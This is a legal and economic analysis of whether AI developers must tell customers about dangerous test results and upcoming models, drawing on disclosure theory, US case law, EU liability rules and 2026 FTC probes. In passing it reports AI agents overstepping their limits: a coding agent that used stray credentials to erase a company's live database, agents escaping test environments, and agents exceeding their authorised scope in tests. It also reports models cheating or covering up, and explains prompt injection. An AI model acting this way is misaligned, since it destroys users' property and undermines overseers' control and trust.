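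Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguished information that can raise the value of a thing from foreknowledge, which only lets one side learn early what everyone will learn later. In his model, requiring sellers to disclose benefits society, but buyers may have no reason to look for useful information unless they can keep it to themselves. If nobody has to disclose, people spend too much on acquiring information, because part of their gain is the other side's loss.

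Kronman distinguishes information found by deliberate search from information found by chance. If courts applied that distinction to AI sellers, a developer would, oddly, have a stronger claim to secrecy the harder it had looked for a danger. Anthropic would have to disclose the cover-ups its staff noticed while Mythos Preview was in use, but it could withhold the results of its trial with biology graduates because it had sought them deliberately.

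Release dates are an easier case because a developer knows its own launch plans without doing any research. A duty to disclose them would therefore not discourage research, though the developer may have other reasons to keep them from competitors.

### When silence is bad news

Perhaps no duty is necessary, because sellers with good results will publish them and buyers will suspect that the rest have bad ones. Suppose five developers sell models worth $100, $85, $70, $55 and $40 to a customer, and customers know that each developer has measured its own model. If none of them publishes its results, customers will pay the average, $70. The two best developers can charge more by publishing, so they do. The average of the remaining three is $55, so the developer of the $70 model publishes too. The average of the last two is $47.50, so the developer of the $55 model also publishes. Customers then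 know what the last model is worth even if its developer publishes nothing.

Economists call this process unravelling. The classic statements are Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and a paper Paul Milgrom published the same year. The argument probably describes ordinary performance fairly well, because a customer who sees no coding score for a new model will assume that the score was poor, but it describes tests for rare or dangerous behaviour much less well.

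The main problem is that customers must know that the seller has tested. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) point out in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that when some firms have never tested, a firm with a bad result can pass as one of them. Customers usually can't tell whether an AI developer looked for a particular danger in its model and found it, or never looked.

Sellers must also be able to prove good results and have little reason to withhold them. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that a reputable independent body could vouch for a firm's tests. That is harder when the result is partly a matter of judgement, as it was for Mythos Preview, or when two developers have tested for the same danger in different ways. A developer may also have legitimate security reasons for withholding the details, so its silence is less suspicious.

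Finally, customers have to notice when a firm doesn't disclose. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* considers a market in which a small fraction of consumers always buy as if the product were very safe. These consumers raise the profits of both safer and less safe firms and weaken the incentive to disclose. Many people probably subscribe to a chatbot without considering what its system card leaves out.

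### A worked example

The strongest version of the developers' argument is about whether to test at all. Suppose a sound model is worth $100 to each customer and a flawed one $40. One model in five is flawed, and nobody knows which until the developer tests them. An untested model is therefore worth $88 on average (four-fifths of $100 plus one-fifth of $40).

If the law requires developers to disclose their results, customers take silence to mean that there was no test, and they pay $88. A developer that tests gets $100 four times in five and $40 the rest of the time. That also averages $88, but the developer has to pay for the test, so it doesn't test.

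Suppose instead that developers may hide bad results and that customers expect every developer to test. Customers then take silence to mean a flaw and pay only $40. A developer that tests still averages $88 before the cost of the test, so it will test as long as the test costs less than $48 per customer. It would be better off under a duty to disclose, because it could then collect $88 without testing.

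The gain from testing depends heavily on how common customers think testing is. If they think no developer tests, a developer that stays silent gets $88 for its model, whether or not it has tested. Testing then brings in $97.60 on average, a gain of $9.60, because the developer can prove that its model is worth $100 if it passes and can stay silent if it fails. If customers think half of developers test, a silent developer's price falls between $88 and what it would get if they thought every developer tested.

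| Rule | What customers expect | Price if the developer is silent | Average price if it tests | Most it would pay for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results must be disclosed | Any amount of testing | $88 | $88 | Nothing |
| Bad results may be hidden | Every developer tests | $40 | $88 | $48 |
| Bad results may be hidden | Half of developers test | $80 | $96 | $16 |
| Bad results may be hidden | No developer tests | $88 | $97.60 | $9.60 |

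The case in which half of developers test is probably the most realistic. It can last if half can run the test for less than $16 per customer and the others can't. A customer of a silent developer pays $80 for a model that may be worth $40. Honest developers that never tested also get $80, although their models are worth $88 on average, because customers can't tell them apart from developers hiding a flaw.

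The example assumes that developers and customers start with the same information, that the test is always right, and that the developer can charge everything customers think the model is worth. It also assumes that the developer can prove a good result, that the authorities can detect a hidden bad result where the law forbids hiding one, and that customers cannot see whether the developer has tested or sue over a flaw. Most importantly, it assumes that every model gets sold and nobody fixes anything, so the test is useful only for setting the price.

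### If the test is useful

Developers do fix flaws they find. Suppose a repair costs $20 per customer and makes the flawed model worth $100. A developer that tests then earns $100 four times in five and $80, after paying for the repair, the rest of the time. That averages $96, which is $8 more than an untested model brings in. Even with a full duty to disclose, the developer will run any test that costs less than $8, which is also the test's value to society. This is essentially Shavell's result for sellers. In the original example, by contrast, the freedom to hide bad results could lead developers to spend up to $48 on a test that improved nothing.

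Polinsky and Shavell are less favourable to a duty to disclose. In their model, too, a firm that must publish its results gains something from testing, because it can adjust its price to what it learns. But a firm usually can't charge each customer the full value of its product, so part of the benefit of testing goes to customers. When demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the firm gets exactly half the benefit, so a developer would pay only $4 for the test that is worth $8. Letting the developer hide bad results gives it a stronger reason to test, and customers hear about more of the good results. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple rule for when this makes up for the bad results customers never hear about.

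In both of these models, the seller knows no more than the buyer before testing. Bar-Gill and Porat drop that assumption, using the example of a homeowner who suspects that there is water under her house. If she must disclose a surveyor's report, she may prefer not to commission one and to sell the house as an average house. Owners who are confident that their land is dry hire surveyors just to prove it. A duty to disclose can therefore discourage investigation by the owners most likely to find a problem. This is a concern for proposals to make AI developers disclose their test results, because developers see warning signs during training. A developer whose model snapshots have started to cheat has the most reason to run a formal test, but a bare duty to disclose also gives it the most reason to avoid one.

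Bar-Gill and Porat suggest that the seller should sometimes have to disclose what it found, but only after the contract is signed. The seller can then investigate without risking the sale, and the buyer still learns about the water in time to act. An AI developer's customer could likewise keep a flawed model away from sensitive files, though it would have paid full price and may feel cheated.

*Exposure to the Unexpected, Duty of Disclosure, and Contract Design* (Pavan and Tirole, 2023) studies two parties who can sign a standard contract that may not suit them. One of them can investigate beforehand and, if it finds a problem, either disclose it or sign anyway and renegotiate later. When the information is free, a duty to disclose is always the best rule. When someone has to pay for it, the duty is best only under strong conditions. It stops people from knowingly signing a bad contract,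 but they investigate less, and someone who learns of a problem after signing may keep quiet for fear that he can't prove he didn't already know. That fear should be weaker for AI developers, who presumably have dated records of their tests.

Pavan and Tirole find that well-designed penalties generally work better than a simple duty, but harsher penalties do not always produce more disclosure. In Dye's model in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (2017), sellers disclose less often when damages rise or when they are more likely to be caught. A plausible explanation is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a product whose seller has disclosed nothing.

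### Harm to people who aren't customers

All of this depends on customers caring about the flaw. Polinsky and Shavell count only the harm that consumers suffer from products they buy. But many of the dangers that developers test for, such as attacks on hospitals or help with weapons, mainly threaten people other than the customer.

Suppose the flaw makes no difference to customers, who will pay $100 for either model, but criminals use the flawed one to do $300 of damage to other people for every customer who buys it. Releasing an untested model creates $100 of value and, on average, $60 of damage, so society gains $40. If the developer tests first and withholds the flawed models, society gains $80. The test is worth $40 to society but nothing to the developer.

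Letting the developer hide bad results doesn't encourage testing here. It did in the earlier example because customers punished silence, but these customers have no reason to. Some real customers will care about bad results, if only to protect their own reputations. Others may pay extra for the dangerous ability, as a security firm might for a model that finds unknown flaws in software.

A duty to disclose may not help either, and could make matters worse. If a bad result allows a regulator to block the release, a developer that tests will lose $100 one time in five, or $20 on average, plus the cost of the test. It can avoid both losses by not testing. For dangers of this sort, developers are right that a duty to disclose discourages testing, but that doesn't justify letting them withhold results, because they had little reason to test anyway.

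Liability can give developers a reason to test. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product does, however careful it was. A developer facing the full $300 would earn $40 on average from an untested model and $80, less the cost of the test, from a tested one, so it would test whenever testing was worthwhile for society. Polinsky and Shavell show that strict liability also makes the disclosure rule unimportant for customers who can't protect themselves, since they know they will be compensated. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care in making its product pays nothing, so it has the same incentives to test and disclose as it would without liability. A court could change that by treating a failure to test as careless. Even strict liability has limits, because victims must trace the damage to a particular model and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that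 costs more than it owns.

### Requiring the test as well

If a duty to disclose discourages testing, the law can require the tests as well as the results. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if the government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, it should make them disclose everything they find, but they say that in practice regulators don't know enough to do this. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one, and don't require any test of how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test for resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but don't have to check whether the smoke is poisonous.

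A fixed list of tests would probably become outdated even faster for AI than for mattresses, since a model such as Mythos Preview can become too capable for many of the tests to be useful. The alternative is to name the danger and require the developer to assess it, then explain and defend its method. This is more flexible, but a developer could test half-heartedly, which is one reason to have outsiders repeat the tests.

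A more modest law could require developers to say which tests they have and haven't run. In the market where half of them test, the $80 price would split into $88 for untested models and $40 for models whose developers had tested them but withheld the results. Honest developers who hadn't tested would gain. They can't easily get the same benefit on their own because, as Polinsky and Shavell observe, a private auditor has no reliable way to certify that a company does not know something. A government, however, can demand documents and testimony under oath.

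Required tests can also waste money. If a test costs $15 per customer and the flaw is the repairable one that affects only customers, the test is worth $8, so requiring it wastes $7. If the flaw is the one that criminals exploit, the same test is worth $40, but no developer will choose to pay for it. A duty to test therefore makes most sense for dangers to outsiders. For ordinary defects, a duty to disclose may be enough, since a developer that can charge more for a better product already has a reason to look for such defects.

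## Must a developer tell customers about a dangerous test result?

An American developer that has said nothing about a danger in its model usually doesn't have to tell a business customer about it. Few developers say nothing, however, and customers' best claims come from what the developer has already told them about safety. A claim also depends on what the tests found. Suppose that testers discover one of these facts about a model already on sale:

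- It can help criminals attack other people, for example by finding unknown flaws in hospital software.
- It sometimes exceeds its instructions and damages the files or accounts of the customer who runs it.
- It is easy to hijack. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a web page or an email, and the model follows it on reading the page.

The checklist of duties gives different answers for each.

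| Question | Helps attackers | Exceeds its instructions | Easy to hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers the harm? | Mostly strangers | The customer | The customer and anyone whose data it holds |
| Does the flaw affect the central function? | No | Arguably yes, if the customer bought an agent to carry out orders | Doubtful |
| Could the customer have found out? | Only with specialist tests | Perhaps in a trial, unless the behaviour is rare | It could learn of the general weakness but not how often attacks on this model succeed |
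| Would a reasonable customer have decided differently? | Seldom | Usually | Often |
| What has the customer lost? | Normally nothing | The cost of the damage | Part of the price, and more if an attack succeeds |

Buyers have the weakest claim over the test result that most worries governments, which is that a model can help attackers. The model does everything the buyer paid for, so the buyer has lost nothing. The victims of an attack never dealt with the developer, so the rules on what a seller must tell a buyer don't help them. A company that builds a public chatbot on the model is an exception, because its own users may commit the crimes and their victims may sue it. That company would want to know how easily users can get past the model's safeguards, and a developer that has praised those safeguards probably has to disclose this.

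### Intel's processors

The closest precedent is Meltdown and Spectre, a pair of attacks on computer processors. Modern processors save time by guessing what a program will need next and starting the work early. Security researchers discovered that a malicious program could use traces of this guesswork to read other programs' data, including passwords. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, Intel learned of the flaws in mid-2017 and kept them under embargo until early 2018. An embargo is a limited period of secrecy that lets a company prepare a fix before hackers hear of the problem. Intel kept selling the affected processors during the embargo.

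Buyers sued Intel on behalf of a nationwide class. Judge Michael Simon, in Oregon, dismissed the claims that rested on Intel's silence. At first he let part of an unfair conduct claim continue, because the buyers had alleged that Intel prolonged the embargo past the 2017 holiday season to protect its sales. In July 2022, on reconsideration, he concluded that they had disavowed this theory and were now complaining only that Intel had sold chips during a normal and reasonable embargo while knowing more than its customers. He dismissed the rest of the case, adding that he did not mean to set a standard length for embargoes.

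The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with him in *In re Intel Corp. CPU Marketing, Sales Practices and Products Liability Litigation* (2023). It applied the test from the chocolate case, which requires a buyer who complains of a pure omission to show that the defect was central to the product's function. The court held that Intel had no duty to disclose the weakness, because the buyers didn't allege that any processor had stopped doing its computations and nobody had exploited the weakness. It reached this result even though it accepted that security might well matter to consumers. The court applied the same test to the ordinary fraud claim as to the consumer statutes, which hurts business customers because they often have no claim other than fraud.

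The unfairness claims failed too. The judges treated the claim that Intel had knowingly sold defective chips as a restatement of the omission claim. The buyers also said that Intel's patches slowed their computers, but they hadn't plausibly shown that the slowdown outweighed the protection. They also objected that Intel had told the press the problem was industry-wide. But the buyers had said in their own complaint that Intel's competitor AMD publicly denied this, so the judges doubted that a reasonable consumer would have believed Intel. The buyers also hadn't alleged that they relied on the statement.

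The ruling is unpublished and doesn't bind later courts, though developers' lawyers will surely cite it. Under it, Intel owed its customers no explanation, even if it knew about a serious flaw for roughly half a year and kept selling, as the buyers alleged. But Judge Simon was at first willing to hear the claim that Intel had stretched the embargo to protect its sales, and he dropped it only because he thought the buyers had abandoned it. A customer could raise the same claim with an email showing that a developer held back a test result until the end of the sales quarter.

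### A flaw that no patch removes

Intel's embargo was temporary because a fix was on the way. Developers have trained models to resist prompt injection and added filters, but they have not eliminated the problem. If a developer knows that these attacks succeed against its model in, say, 8 per cent of attempts, and it has no fix, keeping that figure secret only gives it more time to sell the model. The developer may still have good reason to keep the wording of a successful attack secret, but it can publish the success rate without the wording.

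The customer could also do more with a warning than Intel's customers could, since they mostly had to wait for patches unless they bought a different chip. A company that knows its agent is easy to hijack can keep it away from the payroll system, or have a person approve anything it sends outside the company. A warning about a flaw with no fix is therefore more useful to the customer than a warning about one the maker will fix next month.

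The judges in the Intel case relied partly on the fact that nobody had exploited the flaw. They quoted *Hauck*, their earlier decision in favor of AMD, which had called such a flaw a "theoretical risk". A developer can no longer make that argument once criminals start hijacking its agents.

How a court would rule on the central function is harder to predict. Intel's chips computed correctly throughout, but a hijacked email agent follows a stranger's orders instead of its owner's, so a judge might well find that it had failed at its main job. Another judge might answer that the agent, like the chips, works perfectly until somebody attacks it. The customer's argument seems much weaker for a plain chatbot, which can give a bad answer but can't move money. In either case, the developer will point out that prompt injection is public knowledge and that only the rate for this model was secret.

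### When nobody attacks the model

A customer has a better case if the model does damage without any attacker. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026), the commentator Markus Brinsa describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A programming agent from Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a problem with its credentials while working in a test environment. It searched files unrelated to its task, found a credential for PocketOS's cloud hosting, and used it to erase the storage that held the company's live database.

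This is more like the faulty chip in *Collins v. eMachines*, which corrupted data on customers' hard drives, than like Meltdown. The customer suffers a real loss, and bought the agent to follow instructions. Buyers evidently care about this. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) cites a survey in which 60 per cent of consumers said they would stop using an AI shopping agent after a single mistake.

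A company in PocketOS's position would still have to prove that the developer knew of the tendency before the accident. It would also have to explain why it was suing the model's developer when it had used the model through Cursor's product. Buyers of Nissan cars overcame a similar objection by alleging that the dealer was Nissan's agent, but Cursor sells its own product.

### Silence as an unfair practice

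The Federal Trade Commission can act on a hidden danger when the customer can't. In *International Harvester*, its 1984 tractor case, it found the company's silence unfair but not deceptive. Harvester had made about 1.3 million gasoline tractors, and over four decades hot fuel erupting from their tanks had killed one person and burned eleven others, fewer than one victim for every 100,000 tractors. The Commission thought such a rare accident didn't make the tractors unfit for ordinary use, so selling them without a warning implied nothing false.

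Harvester's silence was unfair because the burns were severe and a warning would have cost little by comparison. Farmers may have generally known not to open a hot fuel tank, but they didn't know that the fuel could shoot out and catch fire, so they couldn't reasonably avoid the injury. The Commission issued no order because Harvester had already written to the tractors' owners.

This reasoning applies well to test results that show rare but severe behaviour. An agent that deletes a family's photographs once in 100,000 sessions is probably fit for ordinary use, but its maker could still be acting unfairly by not mentioning the risk, especially if a one-line warning would lead people to make a backup. If the agent did this in 5 per cent of sessions, the Commission could also argue that the maker deceived customers, because offering the agent for sale would imply that it was fit to use.

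The FTC may now be more willing to treat silence as deceptive. It has asked for comments on a draft policy about retailers that secretly use each customer's personal data to set prices. According to the Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *FTC Targets Undisclosed Personalized Pricing Practices* (2026), the draft says a retailer may deceive people by failing to correct their reasonable assumption that a price is widely offered. Most people presumably also assume that an AI agent will stay within the permissions they give it. But the draft covers only pricing, and the FTC has not adopted it.

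The unfairness theory fits misuse by criminals less well. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan describes a dissent that Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, wrote two years earlier. The agency had penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial and unavoidable injury, and that punishing a developer because others might misuse a general-purpose tool stretches the agency's authority.

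### The duty to warn

Under product liability law, which covers injuries from defective products, most American states require a manufacturer to warn of a foreseeable danger if a reasonable warning would reduce the harm. A product without that warning is defective. The duty can also arise after the sale, when the manufacturer learns of a substantial risk and can reach the people who use the product. An injured person doesn't need to have bought the product or to prove that the manufacturer intended to deceive anyone.

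Victims have difficulty proving that they would have obeyed a warning they never saw. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that judges have made this easier with a "heeding presumption", which lets a case reach the jury on fairly weak evidence that a warning would have made a difference.

Two limits keep most business customers from using product liability law. It generally covers injury to people and damage to property other than the product itself, so a customer who has lost only money can't normally use it. Software also may not count as a product. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) surveyed the sparse case law and found that courts most often appeared not to treat software as a product unless it came inside a physical one. A federal judge in Florida has since let product liability claims over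 a chatbot app go ahead, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025).

Warnings also don't stop a model from helping attackers. Telling users that the model can hack into hospitals would advertise it to attackers. Ramakrishnan cites a Pennsylvania drug case, *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which the court described the manufacturer's duty as a continuum from a warning, to a stronger warning, to taking the product off the market. For a model with dangerous hacking ability, reasonable care will mean safeguards and restricted access, which are closer to withdrawal than to a warning.

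The hospital's best claim is therefore for negligence, because everyone owes a duty of care to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. Van der Merwe and his co-authors explain that a criminal's misuse normally excuses the developer only if it was unforeseeable. The test result helps the hospital because a developer whose own staff watched the model break into hospital software can't easily call such an attack unforeseeable. However, some courts have shielded gun makers even from claims over foreseeable misuse, and courts could treat AI developers the same way. The hospital must also show which model the criminals used, and it may never find out.

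Lawyers disagree about whether a developer is safer with a written record of such tests. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that thorough documentation lowers a responsible company's exposure by proving that it took care. OpenAI tried this defence when the family of a teenager who had killed himself sued it, saying that GPT-4o had passed its safety tests and pointing to its published scorecard. Ramakrishnan replies that the same records can prove that a company knew of a risk, which may expose it to punitive damages. Both arguments are plausible, and much depends on what the company did after a bad result. It will look careful if it fixed the problem but reckless if it launched a sales campaign instead.

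### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024) expressly treats software as a product and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules continue to govern earlier ones. Liability is strict, so the injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

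Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the maker presented the product, how people will foreseeably use it, and whether it meets safety-related cybersecurity requirements. A warning protects the maker less than it would in America. According to the directive's preamble, a maker can't avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect.

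Countries may let a maker escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but a developer that found the defect in its own tests can't show that. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to hand over relevant evidence, which can include internal test results. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The maker also remains responsible for defects caused by updates under its control, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety. Contract terms can't exclude any of these rules.

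Only individuals can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. Property used exclusively for work doesn't count, nor does data used for professional purposes. So if an agent deleted a family's photographs, the family could sue for the cost of recovering them, but PocketOS could not have sued over its database. The law firm that overpaid for a year's access couldn't claim either, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss.

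The maker of a hijacked agent can't reduce its liability by blaming the hijacker, because the directive makes it fully liable for damage caused jointly by a defect in the agent and an outsider's act. The directive is less clear about criminals who use an otherwise sound model to carry out an attack. A patient harmed in an attack on a hospital would have to argue that a model willing to help criminals is itself defective. The text doesn't rule out that argument, and courts have yet to test it.

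### When safety claims turn silence into a half-truth

Real developers rarely stay silent about their models. They describe them as safe and reliable, and they publish system cards, partly because some state laws now require such reports. A customer who can compare the sales claims with the system card only has to prove that the developer's statements were misleading, not that it had a duty to speak.

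*New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) illustrates this with a lawsuit by investors against General Motors and Cruise, its self-driving car company. In October 2023 a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. It owed federal and state regulators an accurate account, and the public heard the full story only after California suspended Cruise's permit. In March 2025 a federal judge let key claims proceed because the gap between Cruise's public statements and the regulatory record was enough to allege that the statements were false and that Cruise knew it.

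The judge held that investors could sue over the executives' claim that Cruise's cars had "Level 4 autonomy", a term with a published technical definition, but not over the phrase "fully driverless", which investors would have understood to mean only that nobody sat behind the wheel.

An AI developer's claim that a model is "our safest model yet" is probably harmless boasting, because nobody can test it. "The agent acts only within the permissions you grant" is a statement of fact, and if the developer's own report records exceptions, a customer who sues will use that report as evidence. Pao, Brien and Quinn warn companies about words such as "all", "every" and "fully", which can turn a general boast into a testable claim. They also recommend plain, non-technical language because it is harder to measure against a legal definition. This advice is sensible for a company trying to avoid liability,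 but customers would learn less from marketing if every developer followed it.

A system card protects a developer best when the developer's other statements agree with it. Under the FTC's policy on deception, accurate details in the text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. The same reasoning ought to apply when a product page makes confident claims and the warning appears deep in a long system card.

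Eight states made a similar argument against OpenAI when they sued it separately under their consumer protection laws on 14 October 2026. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), they allege that it promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing the risks. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* reports that they also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, which is the allegation closest to hiding a test result. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and continues to improve them. The courts have not yet ruled on whether the allegations are true.

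### The FTC's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission opened a national investigation of AI companies on the same subject in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A senior official told ABC News that the agency was examining alleged "unfair or deceptive acts" and potential harm to consumers (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The investigation followed reports that the companies' agents had broken out of test environments and attacked other people's computers.

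On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for information, each more than 50 pages long. Engadget reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* that the agency wants documents about safety incidents and safeguards, as well as some of the companies' marketing materials. Its lawyers can use these to compare what the companies' staff knew with what the companies told customers. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

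Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that by early November the FTC had not accused either company of breaking the law or set a public date for the testimony. Anthropic, which was applying to sell shares to the public, told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Ferguson had said in September that companies must answer for the harm their chatbots do, and that the logs showed the systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. If he holds to that view, a company will have a weak defence if it argues that its agent went rogue. His objections in the Rytr case suggest that he would rather bring a case about misleading claims or harm to a company's own users than one about misuse by outsiders.

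### A bank buys an agent

Suppose a bank in California pays a developer $2 million for a year's use of an agent that investigates disputed payments. In the developer's tests, the agent exceeded its authorised scope in 50 of 1,000 tasks, typically by opening a system or using a password that the task didn't cover, and nobody has told the bank.

The rate in ordinary work may be far lower than 5 per cent, because testers often design tasks to tempt an agent into trouble. The precision of the figure also depends on the number of tests. One departure in 20 tests is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 25 per cent, whereas 50 in 1,000 narrows the range to roughly 4 to 6.5 per cent.

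The bank expects to run 100,000 tasks a year. Suppose one departure in a hundred does $20,000 of damage. If departures are as frequent in the bank's work as in the tests, there will be 5,000 a year, and the bank will lose $1 million. If they occur in only one task in a thousand, it will lose about $20,000. A bank would want to know which figure is closer before paying $2 million, so the result is material. The bank couldn't find this out from a short trial. At the lower rate, it would have an 82 per cent chance of seeing no departures in 200 trial tasks.

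If the developer has said nothing about the agent's scope, the bank's case is uncertain. The bank can't use the consumer statutes. Its fraud claim depends on the developer's exclusive knowledge of the result, which the developer will deny if the result appears in a system card. The bank must probably also persuade a judge that staying within authority is central to the agent's function. The developer will cite the Intel decision and say the agent resolved disputes correctly in the other 95 per cent of tests. The bank can reply that it would dismiss an employee who opened the wrong accounts one time in twenty, however good his other work was.

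If a salesperson has said that the agent "only ever touches what you authorise", the bank no longer needs to argue about central functions or exclusive knowledge, because the statement was false and the developer had test results showing this. If the bank relied on the statement and lost money, it should win despite any cap on damages, unless it signed an anti-reliance clause.

Banks usually send suppliers a security questionnaire, and this bank should use its questionnaire to ask whether the agent has ever exceeded its authority in testing, how often, and in what kind of test. The bank would also learn a good deal from a refusal to answer.

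If the developer runs the tests in the fourth month of the contract, the bank's fraud claim is even weaker. Under the Uber decision, the bank would have to show a duty to speak that doesn't depend on the contract, and a danger beyond anything the two sides had in mind when they signed. A bank that negotiated rules about the agent's permissions clearly had some such danger in mind. A clause requiring the developer to report new test results of this kind within a set number of days would protect the bank better.

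The developer could avoid nearly all of this with two sentences in the sales documents: "In 50 of 1,000 tests designed to tempt it, the agent used access it had not been given. Restrict its credentials and require a person to approve payments." The bank might then ask for a discount, and it might spend $100,000 a year on staff to check the agent's work. The staff would be worth paying for if the loss is close to $1 million, but not if it is $20,000.

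## Must a developer tell customers that a better model is coming?

A developer usually doesn't have to tell customers about an unreleased model, but it may not lie about one. The closest court decisions concern cars and video players. In one dispute the maker announced a plan and later dropped it, and in another the maker didn't disclose its plan.

### One model year only

On 2 July 2020 Dodge's chief executive, Tim Kuniskis, introduced the Durango Hellcat, a 710-horsepower family car. He said that Dodge would build it only for the 2021 model year, after which it "will be gone". It sold out. Owners said they had paid as much as $114,225 (Stempel, 2026, *Dodge wins lawsuit over u-turn on ‘limited edition’ SUV production*). In August 2022 Dodge announced a 2023 Hellcat. Kuniskis said he had an obligation to make money for shareholders, and CarPro reports that Dodge also cited strong demand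 and changed regulatory and engineering considerations.

Owners from seven states sued Dodge's parent company, FCA. They said they would have paid less for the car, or not bought it, if they had known Dodge would make more. On 29 January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware dismissed all twelve of their claims in *Phillips v. FCA US LLC*.

Judge Jennifer Hall treated Kuniskis's words as a statement of what Dodge intended in 2020. Such a statement can be a misrepresentation if the speaker intends the opposite, but the owners had no facts suggesting that Dodge was already planning more Hellcats. Dodge's change of mind two years later didn't make the statement false, and the owners couldn't cite a decision that found consumer fraud in a statement of intent that was true when made.

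The owners also argued that Kuniskis had made a binding promise. Hall pointed to the warranty booklet, which stated on its first page that it contained FCA's only express warranties. Business contracts for AI often contain a similar clause, so a customer that wants a promise about future models should get it written into the contract rather than rely on a remark at a launch event.

The owners did not dispute that their claims required a misrepresentation, so Hall had no reason to consider whether silence would have been enough. She gave them 14 days to file an amended complaint. A Dodge memo from June 2020 budgeting for the 2023 model would have made their case much stronger.

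### The losing video format

Toshiba's customers complained that the company had kept silent. In April 2006 it began selling players for HD DVD, a high-definition disc format, to American consumers for $499 to $799. Buyers who later sued said it sold about a million of them. Sony backed a rival format, Blu-ray, and the film studios split between the two.

On 4 January 2008 Warner Brothers announced that it would stop releasing films on HD DVD. Toshiba's president later told the Wall Street Journal that this was when he first thought about withdrawing. On 14 January Toshiba said it was stepping up its marketing. It advertised its HD DVD players during the Super Bowl on 3 February and abandoned the format on 19 February.

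Judge Debevoise dismissed the buyers' claims in *In re Toshiba America HD DVD Marketing and Sales Practices Litigation* in September 2009. He called Toshiba's slogan, "For Today, Tomorrow and Beyond", puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on. His reasoning about Toshiba's silence is more useful to AI developers. The press had covered the format war for two years as a contest one side would lose, and in December 2007 it reported that Warner would soon choose between the two formats. Debevoise thought Toshiba could hardly conceal something so widely reported, and that a fact buyers already know isn't material to their decision.

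He added that the players still played HD DVDs and that the buyers hadn't alleged Toshiba knew for certain it would stop making them on a particular date. He found no support for requiring companies to disclose their "internal competitive business considerations" to customers, "and thus also to their competitors".

The argument from publicity is incomplete, because newspapers had reported that HD DVD might lose but couldn't report what Toshiba's managers were thinking after 4 January. Only three of the buyers gave a purchase date, and all three had bought in November or December, before the president started to consider dropping HD DVD. Someone who bought a player on 10 February would have had a stronger case, especially as the complaint alleged that Toshiba was still telling consumers on 18 February that it hadn't decided. Debevoise did not discuss that statement separately. His opinion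 is unpublished, and he let the buyers amend their complaint, though he doubted that they could save it.

AI customers know that new models are coming, much as Toshiba's buyers knew about the format war. The earliest retirement dates listed in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* appear to fall one year after each model's release. If so, the company released five Opus models between 5 February and 22 September 2026, six to ten weeks apart. A customer who signed on a random day in that period had a better than one-in-three chance of seeing a new Opus model within three weeks. A developer would argue that any customer should have expected this. The customer could answer that it knew roughly how often models arrive but not the date or price of the next one, which it needed to decide how long to commit.

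### When the product will stop working

Debevoise had been less sympathetic to Mercedes, which sold cars with an emergency call system called Tele Aid. In many of the cars, the system worked only on analogue mobile networks. On 8 August 2002 the Federal Communications Commission adopted a rule letting carriers close those networks from February 2008, and two weeks later AT&T made clear to Mercedes that it would close its own as soon as it could.

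Mercedes kept selling cars with the analogue-only system until November 2006, according to *In re Mercedes-Benz Tele Aid Contract Litigation* (Debevoise, 2010). The company admitted that it had not publicly acknowledged the problem before that year. Some subscribers learned of it only in late 2007, when they went to renew. Mercedes offered them a digital upgrade for about $1,000 and described this to its parts managers as a revenue opportunity. Judge Debevoise refused to dismiss the owners' fraud claims in 2007 or to break up their class action in 2010. Lieff Cabraser, the owners' law firm, reports in *Mercedes-Benz Tele-Aid* that the 2011 outcome was a $650 payment or a $1,300 certificate towards a new car.

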